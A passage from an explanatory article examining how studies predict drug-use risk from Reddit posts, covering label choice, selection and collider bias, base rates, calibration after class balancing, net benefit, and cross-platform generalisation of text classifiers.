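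Level 1 consists of three recovery groups. Level 2 has 22 forums, mostly about cannabis and kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. Level 3 has eight, on subjects such as psychedelics and research chemicals. Level 4 has 32, including r/heroin, r/meth and r/MDMA. It also includes r/OpiatesRecovery, r/benzorecovery, r/suboxone and r/Methadone, where people discuss quitting or treatment, and two forums about drug policy, r/drugwar and r/Thewarondrugs. r/leaves, a forum for people giving up cannabis, is at the same level as r/trees, a forum for people who enjoy it. In practice, a forum's level mostly reflects the drug discussed and gives little information about whether members are using it, quitting or getting treatment.

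The two studies therefore classify the same behavior in quite different ways:

| What a person does | Lu and colleagues' label | Yuan's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Writes about heroin in r/Opiates for two years | No recovery post, so low risk | No change |
| Moves from r/Opiates to r/OpiatesRecovery | Recovery post, so high risk | No change (4 to 4) |
| Moves from r/Opiates to r/SMARTRecovery | No recovery post, so low risk | De-escalation (4 to 1) |
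| Moves from r/trees to r/suboxone | Outside the study | Escalation (2 to 4) |

The two studies also differ on particular drugs. People who mainly mentioned ecstasy had the best outlook in the 2019 study, but r/MDMA, the forum for the same drug, is at the highest risk level in the 2024 study.

Yuan's team divided each person's activity into weeks and gave each week its most frequent grade, taking the higher grade in a tie. A transition is a run of weeks at one grade followed by a week at another. The team found 169,811 transitions and trained models to predict, from what a person wrote beforehand, whether the grade would go up or down. The best model, a fine-tuned BERT, correctly predicted 78.5% of the test transitions. Logistic regression, a simpler method that weights individual words and other features, reached 75.5%. Based on the reported precision and sensitivity, about 54% of the test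 transitions went up, so always predicting "up" would have been about 54% accurate.

But a person's current level already gives away most of the answer. Nobody at level 4 can move up. People at level 2 can move down only to the three small recovery groups at level 1, so nearly all of their moves are upward. The paper's figures for people who moved in only one direction bear this out:

| Starting level | Moved up | Moved down |
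|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,323 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,105 | 1,936 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,989 |

A rule that predicts "up" from level 2 and "down" from levels 3 and 4 is right for 12,248 of these 13,353 people, or 92%, without using their posts. This figure is not directly comparable with BERT's 78.5%, because the test transitions also came from people who went back and forth. Still, the rule can make many mistakes only at level 3, where it is wrong at most half the time if it predicts the more common direction. For its accuracy to fall to 78.5%, at least 43% of all transitions would have to start at level 3, compared with 23% in the table. The paper compares its three models only with one another, not with a rule like this.

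The most heavily weighted words in the logistic regression suggest that its predictions largely reflected users' current level, as indicated by the drugs they named. "Kratom", "bong" and "weed" counted toward escalation, while "MDMA", "xanax", "meth" and "heroin" counted toward de-escalation. A counselor who used the output as a risk score would worry about the cannabis user and feel reassured about the heroin user. Yuan interprets the cannabis words as partial support for the gateway hypothesis and suggests that words such as "xanax" may refer to treatments. The limits of the scale are a simpler explanation, and would also explain why "stop smoking" and "tolerance break" are among the phrases typical of people about to escalate.

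The models also cannot predict who will move between levels, because their training data included only transitions, and 56% of the users never had one. A counselor does not know in advance whether a client's drug use will change, so a prediction that assumes a change may not apply. Moves from level 2 to level 4 took about 39 weeks on average, but the standard deviation was 43 weeks and the range was 1 to 240 weeks. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one client, although Yuan suggests that clinicians could plan interventions around the typical time between levels.

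The study's strengths are that it covers far more people than the 2019 one and that specialists in substance use graded the forums. Grading forums takes much less work than grading 9.2 million posts and comments, and moderators generally keep each forum on its subject. Of the people in the paper's tables who started at level 2, 78% stayed there, which matches survey research on cannabis. Yuan states that a move between forums does not correspond to a clinical condition, and that the large number of cannabis forums at level 2 may have distorted the link between cannabis and escalation. Yuan also calls for more research before anyone bases interventions on the results.

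### Having experts code the posts

When experts label each post, a heroin user and someone arguing about drug policy no longer get the same risk label. Garg, Taylor and colleagues did this for r/fentanyl, a forum about a very potent synthetic opioid, in *Detecting risk level in individuals misusing fentanyl* (2021). They read about 100 posts to see which dangers people described, compared these with earlier research, and drew up 12 risk categories. These include regular use, high tolerance or withdrawal, injecting, combining drugs, looking for a supply, trouble functioning in daily life, and an overdose by the writer or someone the writer knows.

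Two clinical coders then applied the categories to 391 posts and comments. A text counted as elevated risk if it fit at least one category, and as low risk otherwise. The coders agreed well on individual categories, with reliability scores from 0.71 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for the overall risk level was lower, at 0.64, and a third coder settled the 36% of cases in which the two disagreed.

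Under the one-category rule, a longer text has more room to mention one of the 12 categories, which is enough for an elevated-risk label. The elevated-risk texts averaged 128 words, compared with 28 for the low-risk ones. Someone who mentions a friend's overdose gets the same label as someone who injects every day. Taking fentanyl is not itself one of the categories, so a text can be labeled low risk even though its writer uses the drug.

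Garg and colleagues trained four types of model on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest, roughly 78 texts. The models were right 74% to 77% of the time. Always answering "elevated" would have been right about 63% of the time, since that was the share of elevated-risk texts in the full set. A baseline that used only text length and the number of drug names was right 62% of the time. The models classified about ten more test texts correctly than these simple methods.

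The label is much closer to a diagnosis than forum membership is, because tolerance, withdrawal and trouble in daily life are all among the DSM's eleven signs of a substance use disorder. *Using Social Media to Examine Themes Surrounding Fentanyl Misuse and Risk Indicators* (2023) likewise reports that the themes in its material closely matched the DSM's symptoms. But a diagnosis requires at least two signs in the same person within twelve months, and Garg and colleagues labeled texts one at a time. They recommend that future research look at a user's whole history.

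### What people say about themselves

Many people say outright that they are addicted, have relapsed or have been clean for a year. Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) turned such statements into labels in *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts*. Their annotators sorted opioid posts into six groups according to the writer's own situation: medical use, misuse, addiction, recovery, relapse and not using. This separates a patient who takes oxycodone after dental surgery from someone who snorts it, and a worried partner from a user. It also identifies people who describe an addiction but don't want to stop, whom the recovery-forum label misses.

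Specialists found the posts hard to sort. Yang and colleagues measured the specialists' agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Four substance use researchers labeled 300 posts and reached a kappa of 0.46. Two of them labeled another 300 and reached 0.62. The team discarded posts without a majority label, which left 455 of the 600. When the team compared lay annotators' labels with the experts', the two groups most often disagreed over addiction versus recovery, followed by not using versus misuse.

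The best model matched the experts' labels on 71.4% of posts. It reached 76.6% when it was also given the passages that annotators had highlighted as the reason for their choice, but an app would not have these highlights. A model that had to find the passages itself reached 70.3%. Disagreements among the experts account for many of the errors. In the batch that all four experts labeled, the model was right on 92.7% of the posts where they were unanimous and 60.3% of those where they split. Newer models may well do better on the clear posts, but they cannot settle which label is right when the experts disagree.

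Questions are especially hard to classify. The model labeled 20% of the "not using" posts as misuse. The team examined a sample of these errors, and more than half were questions, such as how much of a drug to take. The person asking may be curious, may be about to take the drug, or may have just taken it.

People also play down their problems. One of the paper's examples is an 18-year-old who takes hydrocodone pills daily, has tried to go a day without them, feels a need for them and gets withdrawal symptoms. He adds that his addiction probably isn't as bad as other people's. A clinician might well count four of the DSM's signs in that post. Someone with the same habits who writes only that he enjoys the pills would get a milder label, and someone who never mentions them would get none. Yang and colleagues want a medical professional or social worker to review each predicted label and its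 supporting passage before relying on the label.

### Survey answers and clinical records

Surveys let researchers ask about drug use instead of inferring it from posts. Participants answer the questions and give permission to collect their posts, as in the Instagram study by Hassanpour and colleagues. Some answers will be dishonest, but an honest answer can also be wrong. *Fentanyl Exposure and Detection Strategies Utilized by Clinical Trial Participants* describes 240 people at a syringe program in Chicago. Urine tests found fentanyl in 93.75% of them, yet 64.17% had reported no use of fentanyl, or of drugs mixed with it, in the past year. Many had presumably taken it without knowing. Such errors matter a great deal for the label "uses fentanyl" but much less for "has an opioid use disorder", since a person can report craving or withdrawal without knowing exactly what was in the drug.

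Clinical records contain actual diagnoses, but mainly for people who have seen a clinician about the problem. Most people with a disorder get no treatment, so many of them would be labeled healthy in the training data. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a recorded diagnosis can also reflect a clinician's judgment, social circumstances and limited resources, as well as the patient's illness. A score trained on these records will therefore tend to rate people who avoid doctors as low-risk, much as the 2019 score does with people who avoid recovery forums.

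### Matching the label to the claim

A builder can narrow the choice by first writing down the sentence that the counselor will see.

| What the app would tell the counselor | Label that could support it |
|---|---|
| This client may be getting ready to seek help | A later post in a recovery forum |
| This post describes dangerous drug use | Expert coding of posts |
| This client says that she has relapsed | Self-disclosure |
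| This client would probably report risky use on a questionnaire | Survey answers |
| This client probably has a substance use disorder now | A clinical interview |
| This client will probably develop a disorder within a year | An interview now and another in a year |

None of the Reddit studies discussed here has a label that supports either of the last two sentences. The last one is closest to what most people would take "propensity for drug abuse" to mean.

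*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* starts model design by checking whether the prediction target is a suitable stand-in for what patients need. Builders can also test candidate targets before training a model. For the health-care software, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to find the least biased.

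A builder working with posts could do something similar with a few hundred volunteers who agree to share their accounts and be interviewed. For each candidate label, the builder would count how many people with a disorder it correctly includes and how many people without one it includes by mistake. If 100 of the volunteers have a disorder and only 20 of those 100 have ever posted in a recovery forum, the builder will know to choose a label other than forum posting.

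## Checking who is in the data and who is missing

Volunteers who share their accounts can help a builder choose a label, but relying on them leaves out people who have no account. Most people who use drugs have presumably never written about it in public. Selection bias is the error that results when the people in the data differ from the people a score will be used on. With forum posts it builds up in stages, because a person appears in the data only if they use drugs, use Reddit, post there as well as read, post often enough for a program to analyze, and leave the posts up.

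Losing people while assembling the data can change how common the outcome is in it. A builder who knows the true rate can correct for that. The loss can also change what a given word indicates about the person who wrote it, which is much harder to notice and correct.

### Who uses Reddit

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) puts the share of US adults who ever use Reddit at 25%, from a survey of 5,511 people. The share varies a great deal between groups:

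| | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
| Place | Suburban: 29% | Rural: 16% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian: 43% | Hispanic: 19% |
| Gender | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |

Chi and Chen say Reddit data usually skews young, White and male. Pew also found that Reddit users skew young, but men are only slightly more likely than women to use the site, and Black adults are about as likely as White adults (26% and 25%). The people who write in drug forums may still be mostly White men. Usernames don't show age, sex or race, so researchers can only infer these from what people happen to mention.

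Income, schooling and place probably matter more to a counselor. A publicly funded clinic in a rural county serves the groups least likely to use the site. Chi and Chen also mention a study in which Saunders and colleagues recruited participants through Reddit, Facebook, Google's advertising service and the task site MTurk, and got the most urban participants from Reddit.

These rates are for all adults, and the rate among people with a drug problem could be higher or lower. The rates also change over time. In 2019, the year of the Reddit study, Pew Research Center found that 11% of adults used the site. Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) put the figure at 26%, though Pew changed its survey methods in between. Lu and colleagues therefore drew their data from a smaller, earlier group of Reddit users than a counselor would meet today. Including other forums would help only so far,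 since nearly four in ten adults belong to an online community of any sort, according to Anderson's *Online Community and Connection in America* (2026).

### Readers and writers

Most people who visit a health forum only read it. In *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (2014), van Mierlo counted the posts on four support sites run by one company. On the site for problem drinkers, 449 of 2,597 registered members (17.3%) had ever posted, and the 26 most active people wrote 59% of the posts. Across all four sites, the most active 1% wrote nearly three-quarters of the 578,349 posts. Anyone could read without registering, so the share of all visitors who only read was even higher.

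The share of members who never post varies between communities. *User-Generated Online Health Content* cites a quit-smoking group in which 84.7% of the registered members who visited never posted. In the two British lung-disease communities covered by *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users*, 60% to 70% never did. A small group with an unusual shared problem can be more active. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group of 774 people dealing with a sleep disorder that followed a flu vaccine. Of these, 462 (59.7%) had started or joined a discussion, but ten people started 42% of the discussions.

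Sparse evidence suggests that people who only read differ from those who write, so their absence from the data may matter. Van Mierlo summarizes earlier research on the panic disorder site, which found that people with more intense symptoms and more absence from work used the support group more, while people who only read completed more of the site's therapy sessions. On the smoking site, most first posts came from people who had recently quit and were struggling. *User-Generated Online Health Content* cites a suggestion that people are more inclined to write when nobody else has described an experience like theirs, such as a side effect of a drug.

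If drug forums work the same way, they over-represent bad weeks and unusual experiences. People are also more guarded in public than in private. Shearer (2026), in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?*, found that most Americans chat privately about the news online but only about a quarter post about it publicly, and heroin is a much riskier subject to discuss than news.

Lu and colleagues narrowed the group further by using posts and leaving out comments. Their reason was sound, since people who start threads usually write about themselves. But in the narcolepsy group, 185 of the 462 participants (40%) had only ever commented, so a posts-only rule would have excluded them. Comments made up 93% of the 31.7 million texts that Yuan's team collected from drug forums, and the most active members of the lung-disease communities replied more often than they started threads. A posts-only sample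 therefore probably misses many experienced users who mostly answer newcomers.

Among 100 clinic clients with household incomes under $30,000, about 16 would use Reddit at Pew's rate. About 3 of the 100 would have ever posted there if they posted at the same rate as the drinking site's members, and about 10 if they posted at the narcolepsy group's rate. Only some of those would have written about drugs. The rates come from quite different sites, so the range is rough, but even its high end leaves about 90 clients with no Reddit posts to score.

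### Writing often enough

The next filter belongs to the researcher, who needs some minimum amount of text. Here are the numbers for the 2019 classifier:

| Stage | People | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Posted in any of the four forums | 125,194 | 100% |
| Qualified as a mover or a stayer | 3,056 | 2.4% |
| Entered the classifier | 440 | 0.35% |
| Served as the test group | 88 | 0.07% |

The first cut, from 125,194 people to 3,056, did more harm than the second, which left 440 (0.35% of the original), because the first removed people for reasons connected with how they behaved. In the second cut, Lu and colleagues kept every mover and chose the stayers at random, so the remaining stayers still resemble the group they came from. This raised the movers' share from 7% to 50%, but the size of that distortion is known.

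The three-post minimum probably removed the most users, because the average was two and a half posts. Lu and colleagues also left out anybody who posted in a recovery forum during the first six months. That makes sense for a model that uses six months of posts to make a prediction, but it drops the people who sought help fastest. The heroin user in their case study first posted in r/OpiatesRecovery on day 200 and would have been excluded if he had posted there three weeks earlier.

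The survival model, with its minimum of ten posts, kept only 1.9% of all users.

### Choosing people by what they did later

Only the stayers had to keep posting in the casual forums for 18 months. Someone who wrote five posts in r/Opiates over one winter and then stopped posting belongs to neither group.

A user who stops posting may have quit on his own, changed his username, gone to jail or died. Yuan's team cites nearly 106,000 US overdose deaths in 2021, and anyone who dies early is dropped from the low-risk group, so the death doesn't count against the score. Boredom is probably a more common reason for the silence. Gottfried (2026) reports in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community* that about a third of US adults have left an online community, most often because they lost interest, and that younger adults are more likely to leave.

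This is selection on the future, because the builder chooses people using facts that nobody has at the time of scoring. A counselor with six months of a client's posts cannot know whether the client will still be posting a year from now, so she cannot know whether the model learned from people like that client.

The 18-month condition wasn't necessary either. The label is whether a recovery post appears within twelve months, so Lu and colleagues could have counted users who fell silent as non-movers. They did need data covering the 18 months after each user's first post, which rules out anyone who first posted after about November 2016, because the data end in May 2018. With the silent users included, the movers' share would have been below 7%.

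When someone stops posting, a label such as a diagnosis is unknown from then on, and the model's builder has to treat that person as censored from that point. A Cox model assumes that people who stop posting would have had the outcome at the same rate as similar people who kept posting. Overdoses and admissions to treatment both violate that assumption, in opposite directions.

### When activity gives away the answer

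The unequal conditions create a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with drugs. In their first six months, stayers averaged 9.4 posts and movers 4.5, a gap one would expect when only one group has to keep posting for a year and a half.

The gap is large enough to sort people without reading a word. Call anyone with two posts or fewer in the first six months a mover and everyone else a stayer. According to the study's table of features, at least half of the movers had two posts or fewer, and at least three-quarters of the stayers had six or more. The rule is therefore right about at least 110 of the 220 movers and 165 of the 220 stayers:

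(110 + 165) / 440 = 62.5%

For comparison, the random forest's accuracy on its test group ranged from 65.9% to 75.0%, depending on the inputs.

The forest may not have had post count as an input, since the count does not appear in the study's results. But other inputs can still reflect how much a person has written. If someone has written only one post, the average of their document vectors is that post's vector, and a drug they mention may well make up 100% of their drug mentions. A decision tree can pick up on such extremes, so a client who has posted only twice could get a high score for having written little.

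A builder can check for this by training a second model on post counts and dates alone. If it predicts nearly as well as the full model, the words in the posts add little. Garg and colleagues ran a similar check on their fentanyl texts.

### Deleted posts, second accounts and bans

The last filter is the least studied. Yuan's team removed deleted accounts, along with bots and short-lived users, but did not report how many accounts had been deleted. Lu and colleagues do not list deleted accounts or people with several accounts among their limitations.

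People have good reasons to delete posts about drugs, such as a new job, a custody case or a relative who recognized the username. Clients who know that a counselor will look at their account have one more. An archive may still hold a copy of a deleted post if it collected the post in time. A counselor's app would presumably read only what is still on the account that day, so its input would contain fewer posts about drugs than the data used to train the model.

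A throwaway account is one that somebody opens for a single post or subject and then abandons. Suppose a man writes about festivals under his usual name and asks r/OpiatesRecovery for help under a new one. In the data he appears as two people, one who never left the casual forums and one who never posted in them. Neither counts as a mover, although he did what the model should predict. This will happen more often when people are more ashamed of needing help.

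Bans also remove people from the data. Drug forums commonly forbid members to arrange sales, so moderators are likely to ban people who are looking for a supply, a behavior Garg and colleagues counted as a sign of elevated risk. Reddit can also close a whole forum, and everyone who wrote only there drops out of later data. These losses probably include more severe cases than mild ones, but it is hard to say how many without counts.

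### How selection creates a false link

Besides leaving people out of the data, selection can make two unrelated traits look connected, and a program will learn the connection as if it were real.

Suppose 1,000 people use drugs. Of these, 200 have a disorder and 400 are anxious by temperament. The two traits are unrelated, so 20% of both the anxious and the calm people have a disorder. There are two main reasons to write in a drug forum. People with a disorder write because drugs take up much of their lives, and anxious people write because they want to know whether what they took is dangerous. Half of the people with at least one of these reasons post, compared with one in ten of the rest.

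| | People | With a disorder | Posters | Posters with a disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 400 | 80 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Calm | 600 | 120 (20%) | 108 | 60 (56%) |

Among the posters, a calm person is nearly three times as likely to have a disorder as an anxious one. Calm people without a disorder have little reason to post, so most of the calm people who do post have one. A program trained on these posters would give anxious words a negative weight. A larger data set would not help, because the percentages would stay the same.

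Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causes (here disorder and anxiety) meet in one effect (posting), and the researcher has studied only people who show that effect. It may explain the unexpected 2019 finding that movers used fewer anxiety words than stayers, but the 18-month rule or chance could also explain it. Nobody can tell from the posts alone, because that would require data on people who never posted.

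### What researchers report, and how far the usual defense goes

Researchers in this field know about some of these problems. Of the 60 studies in Chi and Chen's review, 22 (37%) reported poor representativeness as a limitation, and 21 (35%) reported a lack of demographic information. Nine noted that the data did not show a person's drug history or life outside Reddit, and seven noted that what people wrote about themselves was unverified. Nineteen studies (32%) reported no limitation of the Reddit data.

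For many of the 60 studies, this matters less than it would for a risk score. A study of which vaping flavors people discuss can use whoever happens to post. But the review found that 44 studies analyzed only individual posts and comments. In such a sample, each person counts as many times as they write, so a few prolific members can supply most of the "public opinion". Missing demographic data also prevents the standard correction for an unrepresentative sample. Pollsters with too few rural respondents give more weight to the ones they have, but a researcher cannot do that without knowing who is rural. Weighting also cannot add people who never post.

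Defenders of such data usually argue that a score needs data from people like those it will score, so a tool for forum users can learn from forum users alone. In principle they are right. Even the false link in the example becomes usable, because among posters, calm people really are more likely to have a disorder. This argument fits Lu and colleagues' first proposal, an app into which Redditors put their own posts. Their sample still doesn't represent all those users, because neither group included ordinary visitors who write three posts and leave. A builder could fix that by scoring everyone at six months and following all of them.

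The program's estimates may not hold in a counselor's office, the second use Lu and colleagues propose. If the clients there resembled the whole 1,000 people in the example, the program would put a calm client's risk at 56% when it is 20%. Real clients will not match the 1,000 either. People come because they are anxious or depressed, because a spouse insisted, or because a court sent them, and each route produces its own links between traits. On the same page where they propose the counselor's app, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Redditors are probably more open about drugs than other users and that the results may not generalize.

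Posts could reveal a good deal about clients who write on Reddit what they haven't told their counselor. But the client has to hand over the account first, and someone who hides drug use in sessions has little reason to do that.

A clinic can easily estimate how many clients a score could cover by asking the next hundred whether they have posted about drugs under any username in the past year, and whether they would show those posts to their counselor. Anyone who answers no to either question has no score, and the software should leave the score blank. A counselor who reads a blank as "low risk" will be falsely reassured about most of the clients who have a drug problem.

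## Checking the accuracy figures: a worked example

For clients who have posts to score, a counselor needs to know how often a flag is right. The 2019 classifier reached an accuracy and an F1 score of 0.75, but Lu and colleagues tested it on a group they had balanced to include about as many movers as stayers. Movers are much rarer in ordinary use, so a much smaller share of the classifier's flags would be right.

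### From 75% to a count of people

Assume that the test group contained 44 movers and 44 stayers, and that the F1 score is the one for movers. An accuracy of 75% means 66 correct answers and 22 errors. The F1 score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same number plus all the errors:

0.75 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + 22), so TP = 33

The classifier flagged 33 of the 44 movers (true positives, or TP) and missed 11. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 44 stayers, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 75%.

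With only 88 people, chance can affect the accuracy figures a good deal. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For 66 correct out of 88, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a range of about 65% to 83%. The range is 61% to 85% for both sensitivity, which is based on only 44 movers, and specificity.

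The lower end of the accuracy interval is barely above the 62.5% that a simple count of posts achieves on the full 440 users. The interval accounts only for chance in which users were sampled, not for a poor label, kinds of people missing from the sample, or a counselor using the score on clients who resemble neither group.

### What a flag is worth at the natural rate

Before balancing, 7.2% of the study's 3,056 eligible users were movers. Take 1,000 users with that mix and apply the same sensitivity and specificity.

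| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Stayers | 232 | 696 | 928 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

Of the 286 flags, 54 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 19%. The F1 score falls from 0.75 to 0.30, although the classifier has not changed. Its accuracy is still 75%, below the 93% it would get by flagging nobody, which is a good reason to leave accuracy out of reports on rare outcomes.

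The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A quick way to do this mentally is to divide sensitivity by the false alarm rate, which here gives 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A flag multiplies a person's odds by that number. The odds of being a mover are 72 to 928 before the flag and 216 to 928 after it, which again gives a probability of 19%.

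The same tripling produces very different results in other groups. The table adds a base rate of 2%, slightly above the 1.4% of the US population with an opioid use disorder, and one of 20%, somewhat above the 15.3% with any substance use disorder. The results are based on the generous assumption that the score would detect a disorder as well as it detected a later recovery post.

| Base rate | Right flags per 1,000 people | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
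|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 245 | 6% |
| 7.2% | 54 | 232 | 19% |
| 20% | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| 50% (the test group) | 375 | 125 | 75% |

The small test group adds uncertainty. At the 7.2% rate, 11% of flags would be right if sensitivity and specificity were both at the bottom of their ranges, and 31% if both were at the top. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups, often because one group has more mild cases, which are harder to detect. So the table is a starting point for a clinic's own count.

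### Why balanced training spoils the probabilities

A counselor who sees a score of "75%" will probably take it to mean that three in four clients with that score have the outcome. A score is calibrated if, at every level, the percentage shown matches the share of clients who have the outcome. Lu and colleagues reported accuracy, F1 and the concordance index, none of which measures calibration.

Because the forest learned from the balanced group, someone whose posts give no hint either way would get a score of about 50% instead of about 7%.

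If the score is calibrated within the balanced group, simple arithmetic converts it back. Turn the score p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiply by the real ratio of movers to stayers:

real odds = p / (1 − p) × 220 / 2,836

| Score from the balanced model | Risk among the original 3,056 users |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 41% |

A person would need a score of about 0.93 before moving became as likely as not.

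In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured this damage on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They compared models trained on the original data with models trained after balancing the groups in three ways. Balancing did not consistently improve AUC, and it raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better.

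In one of their datasets, 4.0% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. A model trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.027. After the team randomly dropped healthy people until the groups were equal in size, as Lu and colleagues did with stayers, the AUC was still 0.83 but the Brier score rose to 0.184. The balanced model still ranked people well, but its probabilities were less accurate than giving everyone a 4% risk, which would have scored about 0.038.

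The closest match to the 2019 method is a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Dropping cases at random raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, the one clear gain in the study, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found much the same with random forests and a related method on five public datasets. Liu sorted the predictions into ten bands and averaged the gap between the predicted and actual rates. Dropping cases at random raised the average gap from 0.052 to 0.186 (about 19 percentage points). In the most lopsided dataset, where 1.4% of cases had the outcome, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the 0.395 gap mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases that remained. But the comparison sample behind this explanation was also half-and-half, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the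 effect of balancing.

Few people look for the problem. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), none of the 71 empirical studies it covers reports a calibration measure. (SMOTE is a popular way to balance groups by inventing artificial cases that resemble the rare ones.)

The simplest remedy is to train on all 3,056 users and lower the cut-off until the score flags as many people as the service can handle, as Andersen and colleagues recommend. A builder who has already balanced the groups can recalibrate by fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities, using the outcomes of people who weren't in the training data. In Liu's tests, this reduced the error of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. It may not always work so well. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, which Andersen and colleagues summarize, standard recalibration could not fully undo the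 damage. The odds formula takes less work, but Liu found that it works only when the builder balanced the groups by dropping cases rather than inventing them.

Both remedies require the outcome rate among the people who will be scored. Nobody knows what share of a counselor's clients would post in a recovery forum within a year.

The survival model did not have this flaw, because Lu and colleagues trained it on users in their natural mix, but it can still be miscalibrated. It gave the heroin user in their case study at most an 18.6% chance of going a year without a recovery post, and so at least an 81% chance of writing one, when 7% of the users in that data did. This implies that his rate of writing one was about 23 times that of a user with the average 7% chance. He did post, but one case is not enough to tell whether 81% was right. To check, Lu and colleagues would have had to take all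 the users to whom the model gave about an 80% chance and count how many posted.

### Is acting on the flag worth it?

Whether 19% is good enough depends on what a false alarm costs. Net benefit puts that cost into the calculation. The counselor first names the lowest risk at which she would want to act, called the threshold. If she would act at a 10% risk, she accepts nine false alarms for each correct flag, so one false alarm cancels one-ninth of the good a correct flag does. In general:

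net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, TP the correct flags, FP the false alarms and t the threshold. With the 1,000 users above and a threshold of 10%:

0.054 − 0.232 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.028

This is worth as much as finding 28 movers in every 1,000 users with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm costs a quarter of a correct flag:

0.054 − 0.232 × 0.2 / 0.8 = −0.004

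That is slightly worse than flagging no one, which always has a net benefit of 0. People often forget that the score also has to do better than contacting everybody.

| Acts at a risk of | Use the score | Contact everyone | Contact no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.028 | −0.031 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.004 | −0.160 | 0 |

The score is the best choice for counselors who would contact someone at a risk threshold between about 2.5% and 19%. The risk is about 2.5% among the people it leaves unflagged (18 of 714) and about 19% among the people it flags (54 of 286). A counselor with a threshold below 2.5% should contact even the unflagged people, and one with a threshold above 19% should not act on a flag.

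The whole range depends on 88 test users. If sensitivity and specificity were at the bottom of their ranges, the net benefit at a 10% threshold would drop from 0.028 to about 0.003. "Benefit" here also means finding someone who will later post in a recovery forum, so a counselor who wants to find people with a disorder would have to redo the calculation with diagnoses.

### Moving a model to another platform

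The calculations so far assume that the 75% holds for new users. But Lu and colleagues tested their classifier on people from the same forums and years as the people whose posts trained it. A finished model's figures usually get worse when it is tested on other people, places or years, which is called external validation. The most relevant evidence on this comes from models of depression and anxiety.

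In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained models to detect depression in individuals on one platform and found that the models performed substantially worse on others. The researchers also found confounding factors that can lead to overestimates of a model's performance.

In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned four language models on 35,556 posts to classify individual posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. On new posts from the same collection, the models had AUCs of 0.983 to 0.987. On Reddit comments, the three models that had not already trained on those comments reached 0.637 to 0.685. On Twitter, all four fell to about 0.60, and their stated confidence was off by about 50 percentage points.

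Part of that collapse probably comes from the test itself. The Reddit and Twitter texts carried emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted, so that "sadness" became depression and "anger" became stress. A model that correctly classified a sad comment as not showing depression would be marked wrong. They concluded that the conversion was not the cause because four different groupings of the labels gave similar losses, but all four started from the same emotions, so this result doesn't rule it out. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the training collection, 19 on Twitter and 13.5 on Reddit.

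The repairs they tried are still useful to a builder. Recalibrating on a tenth of the new platform's texts cut the average calibration error from 0.364 to 0.044. It barely changed the AUC, because recalibration rescales the scores but leaves people in the same order. When they used the same texts (625 from Reddit, 286 from Twitter) to continue training the models, the AUC rose by 0.216 on average. BERT's rose from 0.64 to 0.82 on Reddit. This was a single run, and the extra training also taught the models the new labels, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the test's labels.

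Labeling a few hundred posts costs little, but learning the outcomes of a few hundred people costs much more. At a rate of 7.2%, 300 people would include only about 22 movers.

Some results are more encouraging. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a model trained on Reddit forums about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The model detected stress with an F1 score of 82% on Twitter posts and 81% on posts from a wider range of Reddit communities. Stress is fairly easy to spot in one post, and an F1 score is not comparable with an AUC, but the result suggests that a model can learn language that carries over to other communities and platforms. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2023) estimated anxiety and depression for US counties week by week, and the estimates tracked Gallup's surveys. That supports using posts to follow a population,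 but not to score one client.

### Moving a model to later years

Language also changes, and a counselor's app would score today's posts with a model trained on old ones. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, took an existing collection of Twitter users, some of whom had announced a depression diagnosis by 2015, and added the same people's posts up to 2021. They split the posts into three periods, trained a model on each, and tested every model in all three periods on users it had not been trained on. Each figure is the average AUC over 1,000 random splits.

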